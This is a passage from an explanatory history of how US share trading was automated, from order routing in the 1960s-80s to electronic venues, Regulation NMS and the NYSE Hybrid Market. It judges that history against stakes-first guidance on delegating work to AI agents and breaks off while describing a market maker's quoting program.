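# Algorithmic and High-Frequency Trading: Automating High-Stakes Decisions for Speed

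## The decisions inside a trade, and what automating by stakes would mean

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to make or carry out decisions about buying and selling shares and other financial assets. High-frequency trading is a branch of it in which a firm trades for its own account, holds each position briefly, and depends on very low latency, the delay between an event in the market and the firm's response reaching the exchange. Until the 1970s people did nearly all of this work, by telephone and on exchange floors. Machines in the United States then took over carrying orders, and later much of the work of quoting prices and handling large orders. In *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, counted over 388 billion shares traded in January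 2026, worth more than $20 trillion.

A single trade contains several decisions, and machines took them over at different times. An explanation that fits one decision may not fit another, so it helps to follow an order from start to finish and consider each decision separately.

### One order, from the investor to the trade

Suppose an investor wants 100 shares of a stock that trades at about $20. The investor decides what to buy or sell, how much, and which type of order to use. A market order is an instruction to trade at the best price available when the order arrives. A limit order trades only at a set price or better. *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures* (Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee, 1993) describes these as the two basic types, although the exchange's rulebook at the time defined 21.

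Suppose the highest price any buyer will pay for a share is $20.00 and the lowest price any seller will accept is $20.02. These prices are quotes, and the two-cent gap between them is the spread. A market order to buy 100 shares costs $2,002. A limit order at $20.00 would save two dollars if a seller accepted that price, but if the price rose to $20.50 and stayed there, the investor would end the day with no shares.

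The next decision is where to send the order. Customers of online brokers have no direct connection to the market, though many believe they do. As the SEC's investor guide *Executing an Order* explains, the order goes to the broker, who picks the destination. This may be an exchange, an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, another division of the broker's own firm, or a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at its quoted prices and earns the spread. Some market makers pay brokers for orders, perhaps a penny or more per share. This gives brokers a reason to choose a destination that suits them, but the law imposes a duty of "best execution", which requires them to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available. They need not examine each order, but they must review customers' orders in the aggregate and compare the competing markets from time to time.

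In January 2026 the broker could choose among 17 exchanges and 33 alternative trading systems (private venues that match orders without registering as exchanges), as well as off-exchange market makers. By the SEC's count, about half of all share volume traded off the exchanges. Most individual investors' orders that can trade immediately go to wholesalers, market makers who fill them from their own inventory. Brogaard (2024) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that wholesalers want these orders partly because they are small and fairly balanced between buying and selling, which makes them less risky to trade against.

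Regulation narrows the choice too. The trade-through rule, which the SEC adopted in 2005, requires trading venues to guard against filling an order at a worse price than a protected quote displayed elsewhere. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule, arguing that markets are now connected well enough for the duty of best execution to serve the same purpose. *Exchanges Ask SEC To Delay Trade-Through Rule Withdrawal* (Corso, 2026) reported in August that some of the largest exchanges wanted the agency to delay.

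For 100 shares, those are nearly all the decisions. A pension fund that wants 500,000 shares of the same company, a $10 million purchase, must also decide how to split the order and when to send each piece. The SEC notes that an institution's order is typically much larger than all the shares on offer at the best price on every exchange combined. If the fund sent the whole order at once, it would use up the lowest-priced shares and push up the price it pays for the rest. So the fund usually gives its broker discretion over time and price, and the broker splits the "parent" order into many "child" orders. In pieces of 200 shares, the purchase becomes 2,500 orders, about one every nine seconds of a trading day. A program that splits and times the orders by a rule is an execution algorithm.

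A market maker takes the other side of many of these trades and has to decide what price to quote. The quote must be close enough to the market price to attract business, and it must change when the market moves, or a faster trader can buy at a price that is now too low.

On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in the early 1990s, a computer system routed most orders, but a person still settled the price. In 1992 about 75 percent of orders reached the place on the floor where the stock traded through SuperDot, the exchange's electronic order-routing system. They appeared on a screen in front of the specialist, the member who ran the auction in that stock and had to keep trading orderly. The computer sorted the limit orders by price and time of arrival. A market order waited for the specialist, who could match it against a limit order, fill it from his own inventory, or trade it with a broker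 in the crowd.

Hasbrouck and colleagues write that for a large order, a member firm's trading desk telephoned the order to the firm's booth on the floor. The booth staff paged a floor broker, who called back from a telephone on the floor, walked to the trading post, and "worked" the order, exposing it to the market bit by bit. This took a lot of labour, and firms generally kept it for orders that needed special care.

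An investor can also bet on the whole market without buying shares, by trading stock-index futures. *Electronic Bulls and Bears* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, defines a futures contract as one that creates an obligation to deliver or receive an asset at a set price at a future time. Stock-index futures apply this to an index of share prices. They trade on separate markets from the shares, but during the 1980s new products and computer-assisted strategies linked the two, so selling in one could soon spread to the other.

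### Handing over the small decisions first

A cautious person might hand these decisions to machines in stakes-first order, beginning with those whose errors are small, easy to check and reversible, and moving to higher-stakes decisions only after the machine has done well on these. This rule appears in current advice about AI agents, programs that act through other software on a user's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Its conclusion, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts the tasks in sequence: "Deploy agentic AI incrementally, beginning with clearly defined low‑risk tasks".

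*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes the three tests under more technical names in its list of task characteristics: criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are), verifiability (how hard and costly it is to validate the result) and reversibility (how far the effects can be undone). The paper proposes giving agents standing permission for routine tasks with low criticality and high reversibility, and granting permission for critical tasks only when it is needed, with human approval where appropriate. The scheme sets permissions at a given time, but it also gives agents more freedom as they earn trust, from working under caps on the value of their transactions to working with little interference.

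All of this dates from half a century after exchanges began to automate, so nobody in the 1970s had committed to following it. It is used here as a standard for judging what people did then.

Errors on the 100-share order are small, which favors automating it. If a router picks a venue that is one cent a share worse than the best, the investor loses a dollar. The same mistake on the pension fund's purchase costs $5,000, and a badly timed sequence of child orders could cost far more than a cent a share.

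The small order is also easier to check. Anyone with a record of the quotes can compare the price paid with the best price displayed at that instant. The large order needs to be compared with the price the fund would have paid by trading more slowly or in other places, which nobody observes. A market maker's quotes are even harder to judge and have to be assessed over many trades, because a sensible quote can lose money on any one of them.

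Trading fits the scheme badly on reversibility. Tomašev and colleagues give executing a financial trade as an example of an irreversible task, along with deleting a database, and contrast both with drafting an email. A trade has a counterparty who now owns, or has sold, the shares. Exchanges cancel ("break") some plainly mistaken trades, but most stand. The buyer can, however, sell again. If a program buys 1,000 shares when the investor wanted 100, selling the extra 900 costs the two-cent spread, or $18, plus or minus any change in the price in the meantime. Selling back 500,000 shares would push the price down just as buying them pushed it up. The bigger the mistake, the less reversible it is, so in this field the first test and the third are not really independent.

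Applied to single decisions, the tests favor automating the routing of small orders first and the working of large orders much later. However, Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Likewise, ten years of clean 100-share orders would be little evidence of how a router would handle an order for half a million shares.

### Two meanings of "stakes"

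So far "stakes" has meant the size of one order. A machine that handles small orders can still put a great deal of money at risk, because it handles them quickly and goes on until somebody stops it. Call that sum the aggregate exposure:

exposure = value per order × orders per second × seconds until someone stops it

If a program malfunctioned and sent 1,000 orders a second, each worth $5,000, it would send 60,000 orders worth $300 million in one minute. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one order every 30 seconds, would send $10,000 worth in that time. The faulty program would need only two seconds to match the pension fund's whole $10 million purchase, the kind of order that a firm would once have entrusted to a floor broker.

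The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) notes that algorithms could place more than 1,000 orders a second. In its example, a malfunction goes unnoticed for two minutes and places 120,000 orders. At an average of 300 shares priced at $20, or $6,000 an order, the orders total $720 million.

These figures measure the value of the orders sent, and the loss would normally be much smaller. Some orders never trade, and a firm that buys shares by mistake still owns them. If all $300 million traded and the firm lost one percent reversing the trades, the loss would be $3 million. The formula can also understate the harm because it ignores the effect on the rest of the market. A burst of orders that size would move prices and trigger other traders' programs, and the SEC worried in the same document that a price shock from one error could spread across markets.

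The formula is useful mainly because it separates order size, order rate and time to a stop, which different people control. Limits on order size, such as those in the early routing systems, and caps on the value of each transaction restrain only the first. The order rate depends on the software and the connection. The time to a stop depends on who is watching and what they can switch off. Cutting it from a minute to a second reduces the exposure sixtyfold, while halving the order size only halves it. Tomašev and colleagues combine their transaction caps with oversight and automatic withdrawal of permissions, which affect the time to a stop. The SEC's 2010 rule added another restraint, a check that blocks orders beyond a preset credit or capital threshold before they reach the market. A working threshold limits the total however fast the program runs. Before the rule, some brokers let customers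 send orders without such a filter, a practice known as "naked" access.

A decision can therefore be low-stakes in one sense and high-stakes in the other. A firm that automated strictly by order size might wrongly believe it was starting with the harmless cases. How we judge the best-known failures of automated trading (the crash of October 1987, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and Knight Capital's loss of 1 August 2012) also depends on which sense we mean.

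### Three explanations of what happened

The usual explanation for why machines took over trading is that there were more orders than people could handle, and that faster traders made money at the expense of slower ones. The Office of Technology Assessment held that increases in speed can mean large profits or losses, and that eager traders eventually adopt better technology, inside or outside the established markets. The SEC has said that automated markets often respond in 1 second and manual markets in 15. On this account, nobody had to show that the decisions were safe to automate before machines took them over. If the account is right, automation should have arrived soonest where orders piled up or delay was expensive, and the records should show that capacity and response times were the main concern and that evidence about errors was scarce or came late.

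A rival explanation for automation is cost and regulation. Floor brokers, clerks and specialists were expensive, and a data line was cheap. Even in 2010, when most of the automation was in place, the SEC listed lower operating costs, commissions and exchange fees, along with lower latency, among the attractions of sending orders directly to an exchange. In 1975 Congress instructed the SEC to use technology to build a national market system with open competition among markets, and the trade-through rule came out of the same programme thirty years later. If this explanation is right, one would expect automation to follow changes in rules and labour costs, even where speed was worth little.

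The last account is that automation did follow stakes, order by order, because small orders were automated first. Figures from the NYSE fit this account. SuperDot brought in three-quarters of orders in 1992 but only 28 percent of executed share volume, so people still handled the larger and more difficult orders. The exchange almost never executed an order automatically. The exceptions were odd lots (orders of fewer than 100 shares), the odd remainders of larger orders, and small orders that a specialist had held for more than 30 minutes after guaranteeing them a price.

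The cost account predicts much the same pattern. Small orders need little skill and arrive in great numbers, so they are the cheapest to automate whether or not anyone has considered what an error would do. Speed and volume predict it too, since small orders were the ones that overloaded the trading floor. Telling the accounts apart requires knowing what reasons exchanges and regulators gave at the time, whether they raised the size limits after looking at errors or after a surge in volume, and whether anyone setting those limits considered the total that a machine could send before someone stopped it.

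## Exchange and regulator records: how order routing was automated, 1969 to 1990

In the late 1960s American brokers were trading shares faster than their clerks could record the trades. Wells (2000), in *Certificates and Computers*, put average volume on the New York Stock Exchange at five million shares a day in 1965 and twelve million in 1968. For each trade, someone had to find the seller's certificates, get them to the buyer's broker, collect the money and register the new owner, and brokers did most of this on paper. A firm that had not received shares could not pass them on, so one late delivery caused others. In a study of unsafe practices prepared for Congress, the SEC (1971) described firms losing control of their records and of the securities they held. For a time the markets closed one day a week, and later they shortened their trading hours.

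Jickling (2000), in *The Electronic Stock Market*, traced the stock market's interest in automation to this paperwork crisis, but the bottleneck came after the trade. In *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971), a chronology for a congressional subcommittee, New York Stock Exchange officials maintained that the trading floor had worked very effectively throughout, while 129 member firms closed, merged or were bought in 1969 and 1970. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the exchange had computerised its price reporting before the surge. The crisis did not directly require machines to carry orders to the floor or execute them.

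The crisis affected trading indirectly. Batten (1980), in *The U.S. National Market System*, a speech he gave in Brussels as chairman of the exchange, recalled that it had alarmed legislators and led the industry to automate trading procedures along with office work. The SEC Historical Society notes that brokers had computerised late because fixed commissions protected them from competition. They then computerised in a hurry. Among the practices that had let matters get out of control, the SEC listed moving records onto computers without keeping the old records until the new system had been shown to work.

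### From odd lots to DOT

The New York exchange had already started automating in 1966 with its smallest orders, odd lots, which at the time travelled by pneumatic tube. Special dealers filled these orders outside the ordinary auction, at the price of the next trade plus or minus an eighth of a dollar. Keith and Grody, in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange*, a case study written after the 1987 crash, write that the change met little resistance because odd lots were not part of the profitable core of the members' business.

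The odd-lot work produced the Common Message Switch, a computer that linked more than 40 brokerage firms to the exchange. Engineers ran it alongside its predecessor for more than six months to check that the results matched, then connected all the firms in a single night. Many brokers had skipped the precaution of a parallel run a few years earlier. The test was easy to define because each message only had to arrive unchanged.

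Attempts to automate work on the trading floor went badly. One pilot project gave the specialist an electronic version of his order book, but too few orders arrived in electronic form to make it practical. A much larger plan, called CENTAUR, called for floor brokers to carry terminals with batteries strapped to their belts, and the members rejected it emphatically. According to Keith and Grody, all these projects failed because many people had to adopt them before anyone benefited, so there was no way to start small. The exchange's staff also couldn't force the changes, because the people whose work they wanted to automate were independent businessmen, some of them likely to sit on the exchange's board. The head broker of one large firm found that somebody had crosshatched parts of his order forms to help the keypunch operators. He stood in the middle of the floor tearing up the tickets and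 refused to trade until he got the old forms back.

John Phelan, a member who later became chairman, asked for something simple, which led to the Designated Order Turnaround system, or DOT. It opened in March 1976 for orders of 100 shares. A broker's office sent the order through the message switch, and a printer at the trading post produced it on a card that looked much like an ordinary order ticket. The specialist exposed the order to the auction and traded it as he would any other. He then marked a number on the card to identify the filled order to the computer, so he did not have to write out its details again. DOT also saved the broker a walk across the floor, but people still set the price.

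Batten presented this as a deliberate choice, telling his Brussels audience that DOT "specifically does not include any automatic execution capability". His best-known remark on the subject was about the Intermarket Trading System (ITS), which from 1978 let a broker on one exchange send an order to another that was showing a better price. Batten denied that ITS was a forerunner of automatic trading and said that its design respected "the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions". The SEC Historical Society applies these words to the exchange's technology in general. Batten was speaking only of ITS, though his remark about DOT suggests a similar view.

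He did not compare trades executed by people with trades executed by a machine. Specialists and floor brokers owned the exchange, and many of them earned their living from the judgment he was defending. He was not describing a technical limit either. Bill Lupien of the Pacific exchange, who had proposed linking the two markets, told an interviewer for the Historical Society that they could certainly have automated the link's executions, but that New York did not want to.

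### Automatic execution away from New York

The Pacific Stock Exchange introduced automatic execution in 1969, seven years before DOT, with a system called SCOREX. According to the SEC's *Automation in U.S. and Foreign Securities Markets* (1989), the fullest official inventory of these systems, SCOREX was the first automatic execution system on an American stock exchange. The Midwest Stock Exchange followed in August 1981 with MAX. Both exchanges traded many of the stocks listed in New York, and by 1989 their systems worked the same way.

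Suppose an investor wanted to buy 300 shares and the lowest offer on any of the linked exchanges was $20.25. MAX showed the order on a screen at the specialist's post for 15 seconds. In that time the specialist could sell the shares for less, say $20.125, which would save the investor $37.50. If he did nothing, the system sold the shares from his own account at $20.25, the best price when the order arrived, even if the market had since moved against him.

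On the Midwest exchange's MAX system, a trade went through after 15 seconds unless the specialist stepped in, whereas in New York the specialist had to act before a trade happened. The 15 seconds let the Midwest specialist improve the customer's price, but the SEC describes no power to reject an order, so the window did little to guard against a mistaken order or a flood of orders. It also helped only if the specialist could read the screen as fast as orders arrived, and by 1989 about 70 percent of the exchange's trades went through MAX. The Office of Technology Assessment found that specialists on the Philadelphia exchange's version could not improve the price at all.

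These regional machines all applied the best displayed price, usually New York's, to orders and did not calculate what a share was worth.

NASDAQ, the dealer market that the National Association of Securities Dealers ran without a trading floor, went further. Until 1971 a broker who wanted a good price for an unlisted stock had to telephone at least three dealers. NASDAQ then put dealers' quotes on a screen, and in January 1985 its Small Order Execution System (SOES) began to execute customers' orders at the best quote available, assigning them to the stock's market makers in turn. A month later the Chicago Board Options Exchange started a similar scheme, the Retail Automatic Execution System (RAES), for options, which are rights to buy or sell something at a set price for a set period. RAES took orders for ten or fewer contracts in options on the Standard and Poor's 100 stock index and shared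 them among the market makers who had signed up.

The New York Stock Exchange was meanwhile moving gradually toward automatic execution, though it did not use the term. From August 1983, if a DOT order was still unfilled three minutes after reaching the floor, the computer executed it at the price of the last sale before it arrived. In 1985 the exchange began using the current quote instead. This default did not apply to stocks on the new electronic display books, which replaced the specialist's paper records and generally brought executions in under three minutes. As the display books spread, the default mattered less, and the exchange continued to rely on the specialist until after 2000.

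| System | Market | Start | Largest order in 1989 | What a person still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOREX | Pacific | 1969 | 1,099 shares | Could better the price within 15 seconds |
| DOT (SuperDot from 1984) | New York | March 1976 | 30,099 shares (market orders); 99,999 (limit orders) | Executed the order |
| MAX | Midwest | August 1981 | 1,099 shares | Could better the price within 15 seconds |
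| SOES | NASDAQ | January 1985 | 250, 500 or 1,000 shares, depending on the stock | Set the quote beforehand |
| RAES | Chicago Board Options Exchange | February 1985 | 10 contracts | Set the quote beforehand |

### What the size limits restrained

DOT's limit for market orders rose from 100 shares to 30,099 in 13 years, or from $2,000 to about $600,000 for a $20 stock. A limit order could be as large as 99,999 shares, or about $2 million at that price. The New York exchange defined a block trade as one of at least 10,000 shares or $200,000, so by 1989 a broker could send three blocks' worth of stock to the floor in one electronic message. The exchange was willing to accept very large electronic orders as long as a specialist received them, but the limits on automatic execution stayed far lower, at around 1,000 shares in most of these systems.

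It did keep one size threshold, at 2,099 shares. On orders up to that size, customers' firms paid no floor brokerage, and the specialist covered trade-reporting errors of up to half a dollar a share, or about $1,050 per order at most. On a 30,099-share order, the same guarantee could have cost him about $15,000. I infer only that somebody had considered what a clerical error might cost and who should pay for it.

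After the exchange added a feature called LIST in September 1985, the size of a single order became a poor guide to the sum at risk. LIST let a firm keep up to 200 lists of stocks on a personal computer and send each list to the floor as a batch of up to 500 market orders, none larger than 2,099 shares. Each order was small by the exchange's own definition, but a full list could total just over a million shares, or about $21 million at $20 a share, about twice the pension fund's $10 million purchase. All 200 lists would have totaled about 210 million shares. Keith and Grody report that the exchange's planners assumed 125 million shares for an average day in 1986. The limit on each order would not have stopped a firm from sending all 200 full lists, though firms had no reason to send anything close to that.

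The SEC noted that people still executed the batch one stock at a time, without coordination. Each specialist received only the orders in his own stocks, so he could judge whether 2,000 shares of one company was a sensible amount to absorb but could not see the other 499 orders.

The exchange's managers treated total trading volume as a load that the system had to carry. Batten expected days of 100 million and 150 million shares and wanted to handle them without difficulty. For 1986 the target capacity was 500 million shares a day, four times the expected average. Keith and Grody compare the exchange's systems to the controls of an aircraft, because a market order that waits 15 minutes could cost a large company millions of dollars. They were concerned about delay and saw more capacity as the remedy. In October 1987 orders exceeded the exchange's forecast of its peak load, and official inquiries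 examined how DOT and SOES had performed.

SOES came closer to limiting the total. By 1990 a market maker had to keep a minimum exposure limit of up to five times the maximum order size, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. In a stock with a 1,000-share maximum, the market maker had to be ready to trade up to 5,000 shares, worth $100,000 at $20 a share. The rule guaranteed customers a minimum amount of trading, but it also meant that any one dealer's obligation to trade through the system could be used up.

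### How much was automatic by 1989

The SEC estimated in 1989 that non-automated executions still made up about 93 percent of share volume and 78 percent of trades in New York-listed stocks. The other 22 percent of trades were automated but accounted for only 7 percent of the shares, so the average automated trade was roughly a quarter the size of the average manual one. Orders that SuperDot sent to a specialist count as manual here. Routing had been automated much faster than execution, and SuperDot carried 128,000 orders a day in 1988.

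No one had built a separate automated system for executing blocks, though some services advertised blocks to possible buyers. The New York exchange averaged nine blocks a day in 1965 and 3,141 in 1988, when they made up more than half of its reported volume. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that the difficulty with blocks lay in finding the other side of the trade without moving the price, rather than in cost. Institutions took these orders to large securities firms, which telephoned possible buyers and usually committed to taking any shares left over.

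Most of the orders that machines executed were small, but big investors also had some electronic help. Instinet, a network on which institutions and brokers could trade directly with one another, opened in 1969, the same year as SCOREX, and handled just under 3 percent of volume in its stocks in 1988. In 1987 it added a service that matched buyers with sellers after the New York close. A rival, POSIT, also matched orders by computer, but an employee decided whether to let each match go through as it stood or call the customers first. Both took their prices from the main market.

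### Why small orders went first

In its 1989 report, the SEC attributed the growth of automation to higher trading volume, better computers and communications, and cost savings, "among other things". According to the Office of Technology Assessment, orders of fewer than 1,000 shares became too expensive to handle in the old way once brokers' commissions became fully competitive in May 1975. Brokers could lose money on these orders or charge enough to drive small investors away, and automated routing offered a way to avoid both.

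Cost explains much of the automation, but deregulation cannot have started it, because the odd-lot programme dates from 1966, SCOREX from 1969 and, according to the Historical Society, work on DOT from 1973. Batten thought that many of the changes of the 1970s would have come without any push from Congress. Regulators sometimes wanted more automation than the exchanges would accept. In 1978 the SEC proposed a switch that would send each customer's order automatically to the market with the best quote, but shelved the plan a year later after the exchanges objected. Regulation did lead to a shared set of prices. MAX could guarantee a customer the best price on any linked exchange because the SEC had pressed the exchanges to publish their quotes together.

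Order volume explains less than it seems to about which trading was automated, since exchanges abroad often automated their busiest stocks last. Toronto's computerised market, which opened in 1977, held about half of the exchange's listed stocks in 1989 but only a fifth of its volume. Tokyo put most of its domestic stocks on a computer system from 1982, but the 150 it left on the floor made up about three-quarters of its trading. Paris had automated everything except its 15 most active stocks. In New York the number of block trades rose about 350-fold, but this did not lead to a machine for trading them.

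That pattern fits the stakes account better, since a mistake in a heavily traded stock affects more people. But it fits equally well with a less flattering explanation that has nothing to do with how costly errors were. Floor members made their money on busy stocks and large orders, and Keith and Grody's remark about odd lots suggests that members tolerated automation where it cost them little. In describing the failed projects, Keith and Grody also give a practical reason for starting small, likewise unrelated to the cost of errors, which is that a modest system could be useful before everyone agreed to use it.

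The limits on automatic execution are the best evidence that potential losses were considered. NASDAQ set the SOES maximum for each stock by its trading volume, its price and the number of dealers who quoted it, so thinly traded stocks had lower limits. This fits a concern that dealers might have to buy more shares than they could easily resell. The regional systems likewise made specialists trade from their own accounts if they did not respond to an order, which gave them a strong reason to want orders kept small. On this reading, the limits were meant to protect the firm on the other side of the trade, and any protection for customers or the wider market was incidental.

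Automatic execution at the displayed price was faster and more certain, but the SEC acknowledged that it took away customers' chance of a better price between the bid and ask quotes, where as many as 35 percent of New York trades took place in some conditions. An eighth of a dollar per share is worth $12.50 on a 100-share order, which an investor might reasonably give up for speed, but $1,250 on a 10,000-share order. This is an argument for automating small orders first. The 15-second window was an attempt to keep some chance of a better price for small customers too.

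Safety was another argument for automation. People had made most of the errors that nearly wrecked the industry in the 1960s, and the Office of Technology Assessment credited SuperDot with eliminating most errors in executing, transferring and reporting trades. But in 1990, 21 years after SCOREX, the office told Congress that no one knew what the costs, benefits and risks of fully electronic markets would be.

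Official documents are good evidence of what each system did and when it started, but poorer evidence of why it was introduced. The SEC's staff were summarising two decades of other people's decisions, and Batten was defending his exchange to foreign regulators and competitors. All of them had reason to prefer uncontroversial explanations, such as volume and efficiency, to the protection of members' incomes. The SEC mentions the rise in DOT's limit from 100 shares to 30,099 in a footnote, as an example of how the systems' "current capacities" had grown. Learning whether anyone studied DOT's errors before raising the limit would require the exchange's internal papers from each increase.

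## Rules, filings and interviews: how quoting and large-order execution were automated, 1990 to 2010

In 1990, machines executed small orders at prices set by people, either dealers on NASDAQ or specialists in New York. Brokers decided how to split and time large orders. By 2010, programs did most of this work. The change began on NASDAQ, partly by accident.

During the crash of October 1987, many NASDAQ market makers stopped filling orders that reached them through SOES, the small-order system. The SEC then pressed the dealers' association to make displayed quotes binding, and from June 1988 a dealer in a heavily traded stock had to fill any SOES order of up to 1,000 shares. *A Material Political Economy* (MacKenzie, 2016), a history of one early automated trading firm, describes how traders used this rule. If a dealer was slow to raise his offer while a stock was rising, a trader watching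 the screen more closely could buy at the old price. Dealers called these traders "SOES bandits", and by the mid-1990s there were more than 2,000 of them.

The dealers' association barred dealers from using a program to update their quotes when other dealers moved theirs. A former employee told MacKenzie that the rule was meant to stop dealers from avoiding orders by automatically moving their prices away. The rule did not apply to outsiders. Automated Trading Desk (ATD), a small firm in Charleston, South Carolina, had its staff sit beside bandits to learn what they watched for, then wrote a program that did the same thing faster. The program could sometimes make $250 on a 1,000-share order.

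### Island

NASDAQ's wide spreads made profits that large possible. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many stocks avoided quoting odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents even though the price steps allowed 12.5 cents. Dealers later reportedly paid $910 million to settle the resulting claims.

A bandit who had bought through SOES also needed somewhere to sell. *Insurgent capitalism* (MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra, 2014) traces how this need led to Island, an electronic venue that opened in February 1996. Its founders, Josh Levine and Jeffrey Citron, had noticed that some customers often wanted to buy a stock at the same price at which others wanted to sell it, but dealers kept their orders apart. On Island, any user could post a bid or an offer, and the computer executed matching orders at once, without a specialist or dealer. Prices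 moved in steps of 1/256 of a dollar, so a user could beat a dealer's quote by less than half a cent.

Island charged a quarter of a cent per share to a trader who took a posted order and paid a tenth of a cent to the trader who had posted it. Its computer responded to a user near New York in about two milliseconds, compared with up to two seconds at Instinet, the older network for institutions. Island had four employees in February 1998, and its share of trading in NASDAQ stocks grew from 4 percent that month to 9.6 percent four years later.

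Speed and low fees both drew traders to Island, and it is hard to tell from the interviews how much each mattered. Programs that posted quotes needed to cancel them quickly, because faster traders could profit from outdated prices. Dave Cummings, founder of the automated trading firm Tradebot, complained to Island's rival Archipelago that he could not manage this risk while its system took a second or two to process a cancellation.

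### What each rule change did

Before 1997, a NASDAQ dealer bidding $20 could keep a customer's bid of $20.125 off the screen. The SEC's order-handling rules then required him to display it. According to Smith (2010), in *Is high-frequency trading inducing changes in market microstructure and dynamics?*, the rules also brought better-priced orders from the new electronic venues into the public quotes. Investors unfamiliar with venues such as Island could then see when those venues had better prices than the dealers.

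In 1998 the SEC's Regulation ATS set the legal status of alternative trading systems. A venue could register as an exchange, or register as a broker and accept extra duties, including publishing its best prices once it handled enough volume. Dale Oesterle, a law professor writing in *Regulation* (1998) before the rules were adopted, called them an assault on electronic trading. He argued that they would burden small innovators and strip institutions of anonymity, and he pointed out that the established exchanges had asked for the display requirement. The damage he predicted did not occur at Island, whose share of trading more than doubled. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra found that the rules had given Island legitimacy.

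Oesterle also explained why brokers were switching to electronic venues. If a client wanted 4,000 shares and the best offer was for 3,000, a floor broker would expect to get the 3,000 and might find the last 1,000 for a sixteenth of a dollar less per share, saving $62.50. An electronic venue would deliver 3,000 shares at once and leave 1,000 to buy. But the client would pay no floor broker or specialist, and nobody on the floor could buy ahead of the order.

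Smaller price steps directly cut the dealers' income. The step fell from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth in 1997 and to one cent by April 2001, after Congress pressed the SEC. David Whitcomb, the finance professor who co-founded ATD, had campaigned for the change and expected spreads to settle at 2.5 or 3 cents, but in most heavily traded stocks they fell to one cent almost immediately. Suppose a human market maker costs his firm $200,000 a year. At a 25-cent spread, he covers that by buying and reselling 800,000 shares, if prices stay still. At one cent, he needs 20 million. MacKenzie regards this as the point at which human market making stopped being viable. The narrower spreads also hurt ATD, which earned its income from them, and it lost $16 million in 2003.

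Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, went further. Under its trade-through rule, other markets had to respect a quote only if a computer could trade against it immediately and automatically. Suppose a New York specialist offered shares at $20.00 and an electronic market offered them at $20.01. If the specialist's quote needed a person to respond, the electronic market could now ignore it and trade at $20.01. An exchange could stay manual, but its quotes would lose their protection, so Smith overstates the rule in describing it as requiring automatic execution. Venues did not have to comply with the rule until 2007, so if high-frequency trading took off in 2005, as Smith says, other causes or firms preparing in advance must explain some of the early growth.

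### New York: from Direct+ to the Hybrid Market

According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, the New York Stock Exchange spent more than $1 billion on screens, telephones and hand-held terminals between 1982 and 1995. By 1990, ATD could send orders electronically from Charleston to a specialist's terminal, but the specialist could set the terminal to wait until he hit "enter". One of MacKenzie's interviewees said this gave specialists "a ton of discretion" to delay a trade until it suited them.

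The New York Stock Exchange's first major concession to automation was Direct+, which executed orders automatically against the exchange's best published quote. The SEC's *Self-regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes* (2006), which approved its expansion into the Hybrid Market, describes the rules for Direct+. The system accepted only limit orders that could trade immediately, for up to 1,099 shares of a stock, and the same person could not enter another order within 30 seconds. In 2005 it handled 11.4 percent of the exchange's volume.

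The 30-second rule is unusual because it limited the order rate as well as the order size. For a $20 stock, one person could send at most about $44,000 of orders a minute. The rule was most likely meant to stop people from avoiding the auction by splitting large orders, but it did this imperfectly. The pension fund could still have bought its 500,000 shares in under four hours by ordering 1,099 shares every 30 seconds, if enough shares had been on offer.

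The Hybrid Market removed both limits. An order of any size could now execute automatically and "sweep" through successive prices until it was filled. Specialists could use algorithms to quote and trade. Floor brokers could place electronic orders in a computer file, although they had to stay near the trading post while the orders were live. The exchange filed this plan in February 2004, the same month the SEC proposed the new trade-through rule. The SEC approved the plan in March 2006, after seven further amendments and 43 comment letters, and the exchange phased it in through 2006 and 2007.

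To guard against errors, the exchange replaced the size limit with "liquidity replenishment points", prices at which automatic execution stopped and the auction took over. In most cases automatic quoting resumed within five or ten seconds. A burst of small orders can pass a size limit and still move a price as far as one large order can, so the price limits came closer to restraining aggregate exposure than DOT's limits had. But they applied only in New York, and a program that reached one could still send orders to other markets. Specialist firms also had to record every message their algorithms sent and hire independent auditors to review the algorithms each year.

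Between January 1999 and May 2007, specialists' share of the exchange's volume fell from about 16 percent to 2.5 percent, and the share of all floor trading fell from about 52 percent to 8 percent. Gerig and Michayluk (2018), in *Automated Liquidity Provision and the Demise of Traditional Market Making*, take these figures from charts by Hendershott and Moulton. Goldman Sachs paid $6.5 billion for a specialist firm in 2000 and sold its New York specialist business for $30 million in 2014. Economists used the Hybrid Market's staggered introduction to measure its effect on trading costs.

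### A market maker's program

ATD's first trading system, about 80,000 lines of code, shows what a program has to do to replace a market maker. One module read incoming prices, another estimated what the stock was worth, a third tracked the shares the firm held, a fourth decided how to trade, and a fifth sent and cancelled orders. In simplified form, the quotes follow from two equations:

bid = V − kI − h

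offer = V − kI + h

V is the estimated value of a share, I is the number of shares the program holds (negative if it has sold shares it must buy back), k is how much it lowers its quotes for each share it holds, and h is half the spread it wants to earn. The program repeats four steps.

1. **Estimate the value.** ATD predicted the price 30 seconds ahead from a weighted sum of indicators. It compared the number of shares at the best bid with the number at the best offer, and looked at the recent trend. The most important indicator was the price of stock-index futures in Chicago, which usually moved slightly before the shares did. Whitcomb and his co-founder, James Hawkes, had earlier tried a similar equation on horse races, and at first Whitcomb simply guessed the weights for stocks. Say the estimate is $20.02.
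2. **Post quotes.** With h at one cent and no shares held, the program bids $20.01 and offers at $20.03.
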